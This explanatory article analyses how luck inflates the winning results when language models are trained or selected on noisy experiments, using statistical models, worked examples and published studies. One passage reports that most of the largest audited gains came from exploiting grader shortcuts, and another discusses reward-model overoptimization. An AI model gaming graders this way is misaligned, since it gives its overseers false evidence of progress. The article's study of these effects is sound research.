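# The winner's curse when research judgment is trained on noisy experimental results

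## How research judgment is trained on results, and how luck gets in

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to tell which idea will work better before anyone runs an experiment. People mostly acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Developers now train AI systems in a similar way, by showing a language model the results of past experiments or rewarding it when an idea it proposes scores well. Most of this work concerns experiments on AI itself, in which someone changes the recipe for training a small model, trains it, and checks whether the score went up. A candidate is an idea, change or configuration that competes with others for a place in the recipe or for a reward.

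Experimental results are noisy, so the same experiment rarely gives exactly the same score twice. The top-scoring candidate has usually had some luck along with whatever merit it has, and its gain tends to shrink when someone measures it again. This tendency is called the winner's curse. It is a reason for caution when a person reads a results table, and it may be a worse problem for a system trained on the table, because the system can learn from the luck as well as the merit.

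### Why train judgment on outcomes

Research ideas have become easy to generate, but experiments are still expensive to run. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that can write code, launch runs and read the results) that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left working for two days on the training code of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the 20 changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent, which is decent evidence that they help in combination, but not that each one does.

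Karpathy's code was 630 lines long and his model was tiny. With larger models, agents can propose more experiments than anyone can afford to run, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of using real outcomes to train a model that proposes experiments. A schedule of 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals for each situation, requires 25,600 experiments. One training run of a 486-million-parameter model, which is small by current standards, takes about 45 hours on a single high-end processor (a GPU), so the full schedule would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

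Judging proposals by eye is a poor substitute for testing them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier expert reviews in which ideas from language models looked convincing but then failed when human researchers carried them out. Experts also struggle to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked specialists in language technology which of two methods had scored better. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, which is about chance. That sample is too small to rule out modest skill. Still, these findings help explain why developers would rather train a model on recorded outcomes than on expert opinion.

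The shortage that makes judgment valuable also pushes people toward running each idea only once, which gives the noisiest results. An idea that takes 45 GPU-hours to run once takes 225 to run five times, so a fixed budget then covers a fifth as many ideas.

### Three ways in which results teach

An outcome predictor is a model that forecasts experimental results from descriptions of the ideas. Wen and colleagues built one from conference papers. They extracted pairs of competing methods, labelled each pair with the method that won on more benchmarks (standard test sets), and continued the training of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs. A predictor can also learn without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues put past experiments into a language model's prompt, each with its setting, the change made and the measured gain, and asked for the gain from a change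 the model had not seen. In their selection tests, the predictor picked three candidates out of sixteen. Both designs use the recorded outcome as a proxy for the truth. If a method won by luck, the predictor learns that it was the better method, and the method's description contains no sign of the luck. To limit this problem, Wen and colleagues discarded ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

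Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high reward. With an execution reward, the output is a research idea and the reward comes from running it. In Si and colleagues' system, one language model writes a batch of ideas in plain language, another turns each idea into changes to a codebase, and a cluster of GPUs runs the code and returns a score. For ideas about teaching mathematics to an existing model, the reward was accuracy on a validation set of problems set aside for checking progress. For ideas about training a language model from scratch, it was the reciprocal of the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Ideas whose code failed received zero. The learning algorithm compares each idea's score with the average of its batch of 256 or 128 ideas and makes the above-average ideas more likely. An idea that scored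 above average by luck is reinforced as much as one that got the same score on merit.

The simplest arrangement is a loop that keeps whatever scores better. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) model a single step of this loop, in which the system tries a change on a limited number of tasks and adopts it if it scores higher than the current version. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) works this way. It runs one experiment at a time, and a change that beats the current baseline becomes the new one, while any other change is reverted. The agent also records every result, with a short interpretation, in a log that serves as its memory in later sessions. A lucky run can therefore mislead the agent twice, as the baseline for later experiments and as a lesson in the log. Si and colleagues ran a similar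 search, in which ideas that had beaten the baseline went back into the prompt as material for new variants. None of these loops changes the language model's weights, so what the system has learned is stored in the code it has kept and the notes it rereads.

Lin and colleagues combine these arrangements. They avoid spending most of the $16 million by using an outcome predictor to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Because training against a predictor tends to favour the proposals it overestimates, they occasionally run the proposals it rates highest and add the measured gains to its records. The predictor's errors need not come from noisy runs, but they affect the learner in the same way, because the idea with the highest of many imperfect scores is treated as the best.

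### Where the noise comes from

A candidate's true effect is its average gain over endless repetitions of the experiment, each with new random choices and test items. The gain measured in one experiment equals the true effect plus noise.

Some of the noise comes from random choices made in training a neural network, including the starting values of the weights, the order of the data, and often dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing the seed changes them. Holding one or two of them fixed seems not to remove most of the variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced about nine-tenths of the spread that came from changing both, though the figures are rough because there were only five models per condition. Training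 amplifies small differences, and *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which altering a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantially different results.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and because computers round, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises people who train on GPUs to allow for variation across seeds, since exact repeatability is often impractical.

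The choice of test items also adds luck. A model that would answer 60 percent of all possible questions of some type correctly will usually score between 50 and 70 on a particular set of 100, depending on which questions are in it. Scoring the old and new versions on the same items helps, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference, but those items can still favour one version by chance. The selection set is the items or runs whose scores decide which candidate survives, and most loops reuse the same one repeatedly. If that set happens to suit a candidate, new items are needed to correct for it, because retraining on a new seed leaves the set unchanged. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that an agent also goes about the same task differently on each attempt, so its score varies even when the items and weights stay the same.

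Luck also enters through the code. An idea such as "weight the harder examples more" leaves a programmer dozens of decisions, and two competent programs for the same idea can score differently. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this *The Implementation Lottery*. They held the description of an idea fixed, had several programs written for it independently, and compared the program that had won selection with fresh programs for the same idea. The winner kept an advantage of under half a point of accuracy. A program's score is therefore evidence about both the idea and that particular program. Luck matters more when code fails outright. Si and colleagues found that 84 percent of one model's ideas ran successfully in their mathematics setting when that model wrote the code, and 42 percent when a different model did. If failure earns zero reward, half of the ideas that would have earned something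 with the first model's code earn nothing with the second's, for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

Rerunning an experiment exposes false gains caused by luck, but not those caused by a faulty test. If a grader accepts only one answer format, for example, an instruction to use that format will raise the score on every rerun. Zeng and colleagues traced most of the largest gains they audited to shortcuts of this kind.

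### Twenty equally good ideas

Suppose an agent proposes twenty changes to a training recipe and, unknown to anyone, each truly adds one point of accuracy. The agent tests each change once, and the results have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of two points. Several of the measured gains will be negative, most will lie between minus one and three, and the best will average about 4.7 points, which looks like a discovery. If someone reruns that change, its expected gain is one point, the same as for the other nineteen. If all twenty are rerun, it has a one in twenty chance of coming first again.

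The idea's first score was the sum of its merit and luck, and by choosing the highest score the agent chose a run with a lot of luck. In the second run, the idea had the same merit but different luck, so its score fell. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, after Francis Galton's observation in the nineteenth century that the children of very tall parents tend to be less tall than their parents. For the same reason, the idea that finished last will probably score better on a second run. How far the winner falls depends on how much the ideas differ relative to the noise. If the twenty ideas had differed a lot and the noise had been slight, the winner would have stayed near the top. Here the ideas did not differ at all, so its score fell all the way back to the average.

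Luck can also inflate a single score. Si and colleagues rated each of their mathematics ideas by the highest validation accuracy it reached during training, so every entry in the table was already the best of several noisy readings.

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first discussed the effect in 1971 (Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). When several companies estimate the value of the same drilling rights, the company with the highest estimate tends to win the auction, and the highest estimate is usually too high.

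### An inflated gain and a wrong choice

Choosing an idea by its noisy score can lead to an overstated gain or to the wrong choice. With the twenty equal ideas, only the first error is possible, because no idea is better than the others. The overstatement, measured gain minus true effect, averages 3.7 points.

Suppose instead that one of the twenty ideas truly adds three points, while the rest still add one and the noise is unchanged. The better idea finishes first in fewer than one contest in four. That is well above the one in twenty expected from a random pick, so the experiments help, but most of the time the agent still keeps an idea worth one point and discards the one worth three. The oil engineers noticed this problem too. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their observation that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued.

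Measuring the winner again corrects the reported gain, but it doesn't recover a better idea that was discarded after an unlucky run. An error can also distort the gains without changing which candidate wins. If the baseline scores two points too low by chance, every candidate's gain looks two points too large, but their ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang include this kind of shared error in their model of a loop. It matters when deciding whether to keep any of the candidates, because a slightly harmful change can appear to beat the baseline.

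Researchers measure inflated gains and wrong choices differently. To measure inflation, Hu and Tang compare the gain on the selection set with the gain on a held-out set, whose items played no part in the choice. To measure wrong choices, Zeng and colleagues use many runs to establish which of two candidates is better, then check how often a selection rule picks that one. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the better candidate was picked about half the time, and the loops' recorded scores rose while the candidates they were selecting did not improve.

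Which harm matters more depends on how the learner uses a result. Inflated gains don't hurt a predictor that learns only which of two ideas won, as long as the order is right, but they do hurt one that learns the size of gains, particularly if its records come mostly from winners. Reinforcement learning that compares each idea with its batch average removes any error the whole batch shares, such as one from a weak baseline run, but the luck of each individual run remains in the reward.

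## How much the best of several noisy results overstates its merit

Twenty equally good ideas are an extreme case. In most batches some ideas are better than others, so the winner's score partly reflects its merit, and a simple model shows how much.

### The normal selection model

The usual model treats each candidate's true effect as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². The experiment adds independent normal noise with mean zero and variance e². Variances of independent quantities add, so measured gains have mean μ and variance s² + e². The standard deviations, s and e, are in the same units as the gains, here points of accuracy.

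Reliability is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from true differences:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in merit is zero if all the candidates are equally good and one if the experiment has no noise. It equals the correlation between the scores from two independent runs of the same batch, so a developer can estimate it by running the batch twice.

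A candidate with a measured gain of m has an expected true effect of

μ + h²(m − μ)

The best straight-line prediction of true effects from measured gains has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured gains. Since the noise is unrelated to merit, the covariance is s², and the slope is s²/(s² + e²), or h². When merit and noise are both normally distributed, no curve predicts better than this line. A candidate whose measured gain is five points above average therefore has a true effect that is, on average, only 5h² points above the average true effect. Replacing the measured gain with the expected true effect is a correction called shrinkage.

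The symbol h² comes from animal breeding, where it stands for heritability. If a farmer breeds only from animals far above the herd's average on some trait, the offspring exceed that average by h² times as much as their parents did. Hu and Tang point out that the winner of a batch of research candidates follows the same "breeder's equation".

The winner is the candidate with the highest measured gain. Nothing else about it influences the choice, so the prediction formula applies to it as it does to the others. The only missing piece is how high the winning score will be. Let κ be the average maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Then, for the best of K candidates,

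expected measured gain = μ + κ√(s² + e²)

expected true effect = μ + h²κ√(s² + e²)

The expected overstatement is the difference between the two, which simplifies to κe²/√(s² + e²). If the candidates are all equal, s is zero and the overstatement is κe. For twenty equal candidates, κ is about 1.87, so with two points of noise the overstatement is about 3.7 points, as found earlier.

Now suppose the true effects of sixteen candidates differ a little, averaging zero with a standard deviation of one point, while the noise still has a standard deviation of two. Reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and κ is 1.77. The winner's measured gain averages about 3.96 points and its true effect about 0.79, so four-fifths of the measured gain comes from noise.

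The experiments were still worth running. A candidate picked at random would have an average merit of zero, and even the winner of noiseless experiments would average only 1.77 points. One noisy run per candidate captures about 45 percent of that gain. In general this fraction is h, the square root of the reliability, so choosing by noisy results works rather better than the inflated scores might suggest.

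### What happens as the batch grows

For one of K draws to be the highest, the other K − 1 must all fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the resulting formula, which for the maximum is

κ = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integral has to be worked out numerically for most values of K. Tables often list the expected range instead, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest draws, and since the bell curve is symmetric κ is half of that. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists ranges of 4.498 for 50 draws and 5.015 for 100. The familiar shortcut √(2 ln K) is poor for small batches. As Hu and Tang note, it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the right value is 1.03.

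With s = 1 and e = 2, as before, the winner fares as follows:

| Candidates (K) | κ | Measured gain | True effect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.96 | 0.79 | 3.17 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.03 | 1.01 | 4.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Both the measured gain and the true effect rise with K, and because μ is zero here, the true effect stays at a fifth of the measured gain. Each additional candidate adds less than the one before. Going from 50 candidates to 100 doubles the cost of the experiments and raises the winner's true effect by about a tenth of a point, but its measured gain by more than half a point.

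A developer with a fixed budget could test fewer candidates more times each. If sixteen runs go to eight candidates twice each, the noise variance of each average falls from four to two. The winner is then worth 0.82 points and measures 2.47. With four candidates tested four times each, the winner is worth 0.73 and measures 1.46. The three plans find winners of nearly the same quality, but the overstatement falls from 3.17 points to 1.64 and then to 0.73. Someone who only wants a good recipe therefore has little reason to prefer one plan over another, but someone who will train a model on the recorded gains has a strong reason to prefer the repeats.

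### The optimizer's curse

The exact figures assume bell curves, but the option with the highest estimate disappoints on average even without that assumption. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this surprise is unpleasant on average for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated measurements.

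Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate does not, on average, understate its true value. The chosen option, A, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, B, or the decision maker would have chosen B. A and B may be the same option. A's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. So A's estimate exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's. Which option is B does not depend on the estimates, so the error in B's estimate averages zero, and the error in A's must average zero or more. The proof does not assume normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors.

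The overstatement is smaller when the candidates' true values are further apart. With three equally good options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time and the overstatement averages 0.54. At a spacing of two, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces the overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05 that a faulty simulation produced in the original paper. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table. The corrected numbers show a substantial overstatement even when the experiment usually picks the best option.

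A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but need not make the decision a bad one. In the normal model, with equally noisy measurements, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. The post also shows that, over a series of separate choices between two options, the sum of the chosen options' estimates overstates the value of the whole plan. The same happens when someone tunes a training recipe one setting at a time. If fifty settings each offer two equally good values, and each value's measured gain has one point of independent noise, then on average each winning value looks 0.56 points better than it is. Random errors partly cancel when added, but this bias is always upward, so over fifty settings it adds up to 28 points.

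### Errors that all the candidates share

Candidates in a batch usually face the same test items and the same baseline run, so they share some of the error. Like the weak baseline run described earlier, this shared error doesn't change their order. Smith and Winkler's paper gives an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times out of four, so it overstates the option's merit on average. If the errors are always identical, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero.

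Hu and Tang build this into the normal model by splitting the noise variance e² into a part shared by the whole batch and a part specific to each candidate. Only the second part can reorder the candidates, so only that part belongs in the formulas for reliability and overstatement. If half of the noise variance in the sixteen-candidate example is shared, the relevant noise variance falls from four to two, reliability rises from 0.2 to one third, and the expected overstatement falls from 3.17 points to 2.04. This split is realistic, since roughly 40 to 56 percent of the variance was shared in Hu and Tang's own loops.

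A developer who measures the noise by rerunning one candidate and the baseline, and then puts all of that noise into the formula, will therefore expect too much shrinkage. Shared error still makes the gains in any one batch less certain, because it can make them all too high or all too low. If each batch uses fresh test items, the shared error averages zero across batches, unless someone rejects the batches that look bad.

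### Keeping only what beats the baseline

A loop that keeps only improvements ranks its candidates, then discards the winner if its measured gain is not above zero. This second step creates its own bias, even when there is only one candidate.

Suppose a single change has a true effect of −e, where e is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaged over all possible runs, the measurement is correct. But the loop adopts the change only when the noise exceeds +e, which happens about 16 percent of the time. When normally distributed noise exceeds e, it averages about 1.53e, so the measured gain of an adopted change is too high by that amount on average. If e is two points, a change that is truly two points worse is adopted with an average measured gain of about one point.

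The worse the typical proposal, the more luck it needs to pass, so this bias is largest when most proposals are harmful. Changes also pass more easily when their batch's baseline did badly by chance, so the error shared across a batch no longer averages zero among adopted changes. A loop's log of accepted changes is therefore more biased than a full record of everything it tried, and many systems learn mainly from the accepted changes.

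### Progress on paper while quality falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for.

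In this broad sense, every example so far is regressional Goodhart, including those in which selection helped. It becomes harmful when proposals are on average worse than what the system already has. Hu and Tang analyze the extreme case, in which the candidates do not truly differ (s = 0) and all of them do harm (μ < 0). No candidate is then better than another, and every change the loop adopts makes the system worse even though its measured gain is positive.

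Suppose each change lowers the true score by one point, and measurements have two points of independent noise, with fresh test items in every round. A loop that tries one change per round adopts it 31 percent of the time. With four candidates per round, it adopts one of them 77 percent of the time, and with sixteen, almost always. The sixteen-candidate loop loses about ten points over ten rounds, while its logged improvements add up to about 25. Trying more candidates increases the loss because it raises the chance that noise will make a harmful change look like an improvement. Larger test sets reduce the loss. Sixteen times as many items would cut the noise to half a point, and the sixteen-candidate loop would then adopt a change in about 31 percent of rounds.

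This can happen even when the candidates differ in merit. The expected true effect of the best of K is negative whenever the average harm exceeds h²κ√(s² + e²), which is 0.79 points in the sixteen-candidate example. If the average proposal there costs 1.5 points, the winner measures about 2.5 points better than the baseline on average but is really 0.7 points worse. Under this model the winner is still a better choice than a random proposal, but keeping the old version would be better than either. In such cases the loop should accept a proposal only if its measured gain is well above zero.

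These calculations assume that proposal quality stays the same from round to round, but in practice it would probably change as the recipe got better or worse. The results also differ for a loop that reuses its test items.

### Two quantities called the winner's curse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two meanings of "winner's curse" in work on A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies use to choose between versions of a product. The selective winner's curse, which is the overstatement discussed so far, is the winner's measured value minus its true value. The global winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the true value of the best option, which may not be the winner.

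The difference between the two is regret, the value lost by choosing something other than the best:

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In the sixteen-candidate example, the winner's measured value is 3.96 points and its true value is 0.79, while the best candidate in the batch has a true value of 1.77 on average. The selective curse is therefore 3.17 points, the global curse is 2.19, and the regret, which is the difference between them, is 0.98. Regret can't be negative, so the global curse is never larger than the selective curse. The two are equal when the loop picks the best candidate or when all the candidates are equally good.

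A study that reports the smaller figure may seem to have found a milder curse when it has only used a different definition. The two definitions also require different evidence. The selective curse can be estimated by measuring the winner again, but the global curse and the regret depend on the best candidate, and identifying it requires measuring the other candidates again too. Berman and colleagues found that a correction that performs well on one of these quantities can perform poorly on another. For a system meant to learn research judgment, regret is arguably the most direct test, because it depends only on which idea the system picked.

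### Where the normal model fails

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected merit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same variance ratio for language models trained against an imperfect learned reward, and notes that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score. In its experiments quality rose and then fell, so either the noise was not normal or something besides noise affected the results.

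The shape of the distribution of true effects can matter just as much. In a field where one idea in a hundred adds ten points and the rest add nothing, the true effects have a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one, so with two points of noise the reliability is again about 0.2. The normal formula turns a measured gain of nine points into an expected true effect of 1.9, and a measured gain of four into 0.9. Both estimates are badly wrong, because a score of nine almost certainly comes from one of the rare good ideas, which makes the expected effect close to ten, while a score of four is nearly always luck on a worthless idea. The formula shrinks every score by the same proportion, but here large gains should hardly shrink and moderate ones should shrink almost to zero.

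Hu and Tang found the opposite skew when language models rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, most proposals did harm, and a few were catastrophic. Those catastrophes make the true effects look widely spread, which raises h², but they give no information about the candidates that might win. Suppose nine ideas in ten have true effects spread around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the tenth loses about twenty points. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the calculated reliability is 0.9. For an idea that measures 3.8 points, the normal formula then gives an expected true effect of 3.2 points, which is far too high. An idea that loses twenty points could not plausibly have scored 3.8, and among the other ideas the reliability is only 0.2, so the expected true effect is about 0.8 points. Hu and Tang's predictions were more accurate when they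 used the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal distribution.

When noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, strict selection can end up no better than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well a measure tracks its goal among the top-scoring options. With normal merit and normal noise, the correlation weakens as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. They also tested merit spread evenly between zero and one, with noise that had a power-law tail. Even when the standard deviation of the noise was only 1/256 of that of merit, stricter selection at first improved the chosen options and then made them sharply worse, until they were no better than a random pick. Because merit in this setup cannot exceed one but the noise has no upper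 limit, the highest scores can only come from extreme errors.

When merit has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses and the top scores become excellent guides to merit, as with the one idea in a hundred. How far to trust an extraordinary score depends on whether it is more likely to come from an extraordinary idea or an extraordinary error. Accuracy on a large test set averages many right and wrong answers, so the error from the choice of items is usually close to normal. Bugs and exploitable graders are likelier sources of extreme errors, and a developer who sees an enormous gain has good reason to check for them.

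The model also assumes that every candidate is equally noisy. Suppose ten steady changes each add one point with half a point of noise, while ten unstable ones each subtract one point with four points of noise. An unstable change has the highest measured result more than nine times in ten, usually with a measured gain of around five points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the noise has its heaviest tails for the worst options, the expected merit of the selected options can fall without limit, even though the noise averages zero for every option. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies the general case in which error and merit are not independent.

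Finally, both the normal model and the optimizer's curse theorem assume unbiased estimates. Experiments on fresh items can provide nearly unbiased estimates, but an outcome predictor may not. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictor is accurate overall, its data come from randomised trials, and separate samples are used to choose an option and to evaluate it. The chosen option still yields none of the predicted gain, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. The predictor has the wrong form in a region where data are scarce, and the option with the highest forecast lies in that region. The predictor's average accuracy barely reflects this error because few past cases lie there.

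## When a learner mistakes luck for merit

The formulas so far describe the score of a chosen idea. A learner then turns recorded scores into forecasts or habits that affect which ideas come next. Depending on the training method, the effect of luck either averages out as results accumulate or is as large after a million results as after ten.

### Learning from every result

Suppose a lab trains an outcome predictor on descriptions of every idea it has tried, including failures, along with each idea's measured gain. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predictor's forecasts and those gains. When the predictor cannot distinguish several ideas, it gives them all the same forecast, and the forecast with the smallest squared error is their average measured gain. Because the noise averages zero, this average approaches the average true effect of such ideas as records accumulate.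 One lucky gain of five points among forty similar ideas that mostly did nothing barely changes it. The predictor therefore shrinks extreme results without any special correction.

The training data has to include the experiments that showed no gain. If a lab tests ideas that have no effect, the noise has a standard deviation of two points, and the lab records only positive results, the average recorded gain is 1.6 points.

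The protection also disappears if the predictor memorises single results. A large language model can tell almost any two descriptions apart, so it can learn to return each idea's own recorded gain, including the part due to luck. In the earlier example, true effects have a standard deviation of one point and noise has a standard deviation of two. A predictor that repeats each recorded gain then has a mean squared error of 4 against the true effects, compared with 1 for forecasting the overall average for every idea and 0.8 for multiplying each gain by the reliability of 0.2. A perfect memoriser has no error on the training records, so a developer has to check the forecasts against results not used in training.

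### Learning only from winners

Now suppose the lab keeps only the winner of each batch of sixteen. The winners' measured gains average 3.96 points, but their true gains average 0.79. A predictor trained on these records will learn to forecast gains of about four points for ideas of this kind, about five times the true average. Training on more records makes the forecast more precise but doesn't remove this error, because the upward error is the same on average in every batch.

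This inflation preserves the order of the ideas if all the experiments are equally noisy, but it can change the order if noise levels differ. A second lab might have ideas that are just as good and varied, but experiments with only half a point of noise. Its winners would measure 1.98 points and truly be worth 1.58. A learner that sees the winners from both labs will conclude that the noisy lab's winners are twice as good as the second lab's, when they are really half as good.

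### Why winner-only training favours volatile ideas

Many systems skip the forecasts and train a model to produce more ideas like the successful ones. Russo (2026) analyses this practice, also known by names such as rejection sampling, in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. By Bayes' rule, a model that imitates successes perfectly will propose each kind of idea in proportion to how often it was proposed before, multiplied by its success rate. What the model proposes therefore depends heavily on how "success" is defined.

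Suppose a lab tries two families of ideas equally often, and every idea in both truly adds one point. The measured gains have one point of noise in the steady family and three in the volatile family. The lab counts a result as a success if the measured gain exceeds some threshold.

| Bar (points) | Steady ideas that pass | Volatile ideas that pass | Volatile share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
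| 0 | 84% | 63% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 37% | 70% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 25% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 16% | 99% |

With a bar of three points, a model that imitates the successes will propose volatile ideas 92 percent of the time. The share of its ideas that pass rises from 14 to 23 percent, which looks like progress, but the ideas are no better than before. Favoring volatile ideas also makes the lab's experiments noisier, so the next round's results will depend more on luck.

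The harm is greater when the volatile ideas are worse than the others instead of equally good. If the volatile ideas had no true effect, they would still make up seven in eight of the successes at the three-point bar, and the average true effect of the model's proposals would fall from half a point to an eighth of a point.

Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and this example is consistent with the theorem. The model succeeds more often, but success here is only a proxy for merit. When success matches the real objective, the method's weakness is that it changes the model too little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the model initially chooses them equally often. One round of imitation raises its success rate from 50 percent to 50.005 percent.

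That caution explains why people set high bars, which work up to a point. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, one of which reliably scores around 0.9 on a scale from zero to one. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly score near zero or one. With a bar at 0.8, the good option passes 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile one about 30 percent, so imitating the successes improves the average result quickly. With a bar at 0.99, the good option passes 1.5 percent of the time and the volatile one about 6 percent, so imitating the successes makes the average result worse.

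Russo also describes a version that avoids the problem. The developer rescales results to lie between zero and one, then counts each as a success with a probability equal to its score, so a result of 0.9 is a success nine times in ten. An idea's success rate then equals its average score, and volatile results give it no advantage. This version learns slowly, however, because ideas with similar averages have similar success rates.

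A model trained on failures as well as successes can still mistake luck for merit if the developer later asks it only for spectacular results. Some methods train a model on all the records to learn which actions tended to go with which outcomes, then prompt it with a high target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this can fail badly when outcomes are partly random, because the actions before a good outcome may not have caused it. In the two-family example, a measured gain of five points is about 400 times as likely to come from a volatile idea as from a steady one, so a model asked for a five-point idea would almost always propose a volatile one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general error as choosing actions for the upper tail of their outcomes when the goal is a high average.

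Research is a search for the best idea, so favoring the upper tail makes sense if the high scores there reflect merit. A family whose ideas are mostly useless but occasionally excellent deserves more attention than one whose ideas are all mediocre. But a single run per idea can't distinguish the first family from a mediocre one with noisy experiments, because both produce the same spread of scores. Repeated runs of the same ideas can tell them apart.

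### Learning which of two ideas won

Inflated gains do little harm to a learner trained only on which of two ideas won, but a noisy experiment can also get the order wrong. Suppose idea A truly beats idea B by δ points and each result comes from one run with normal noise of standard deviation e. Subtracting one result from the other adds the two noise variances, so the measured difference has mean δ and standard deviation e√2. B wins if this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

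Φ(−δ / (e√2))

where Φ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below the given value. When the true difference equals the noise of one run, the worse idea wins 24 percent of the time. At half that difference it wins 36 percent of the time, and at twice that difference 8 percent. Averaging four runs of each idea halves the noise, which would cut the 24 percent to 8.

In the sixteen-candidate example, the label on a random pair of ideas has a 35 percent chance of being wrong. Even a judge who knew every true effect would agree with only 65 percent of the labels, so a developer who treated the labels as the truth would badly underrate the judge. Discarding pairs with close results helps somewhat. When the measured gains differ by five points, the label is right about 79 percent of the time, but only about one pair in nine differs by that much or more.

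A learner can still rank ideas correctly when some of its labels are wrong. If it trains on many comparable pairs to predict the probability that A will win, its estimate will approach 76 percent when A is better by one noise unit, so it will favour the better idea. Pairwise comparison also gives volatile ideas no advantage. If the noise is symmetric, two equally good ideas each win half their contests, however much their noise levels differ. This is an advantage over learning from the top of a large batch, where volatile ideas supply most of the winners.

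The labels mislead more systematically when the noise is lopsided. An idea that adds one point in nine runs out of ten and loses twenty points in the tenth has an average effect of −1.1 points. It still wins 90 percent of comparisons with an idea that never has any effect, so more labels only strengthen the learner's preference for it. A model that memorises the label of each pair also learns the luck behind that label, as with forecasts of gains.

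### Fresh noise in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner proposes the ideas itself. After each batch, training shifts its weights along the policy gradient, which is the average over the batch of

(reward − batch average) × (the direction that makes this idea more probable)

The direction depends on the idea and on the learner's current weights, but not on how lucky the run was. So if the noise averages zero for every idea, it adds nothing to the expected shift. A lucky run makes an idea somewhat too probable, but over many new runs the lucky and unlucky shifts cancel.

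Noise still makes each shift less accurate. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. If only true differences between ideas count as signal, its argument gives a limit of √G × s/e for a batch of G ideas, where s is the standard deviation of true effects and e is that of the noise. With s = 1 and e = 2, the ratio is at most 2 for sixteen ideas and 4 for sixty-four. If the ideas are equally good, there is no signal and the weights take a random walk. Their expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a learner can come to favour one of several equal ideas by chance.

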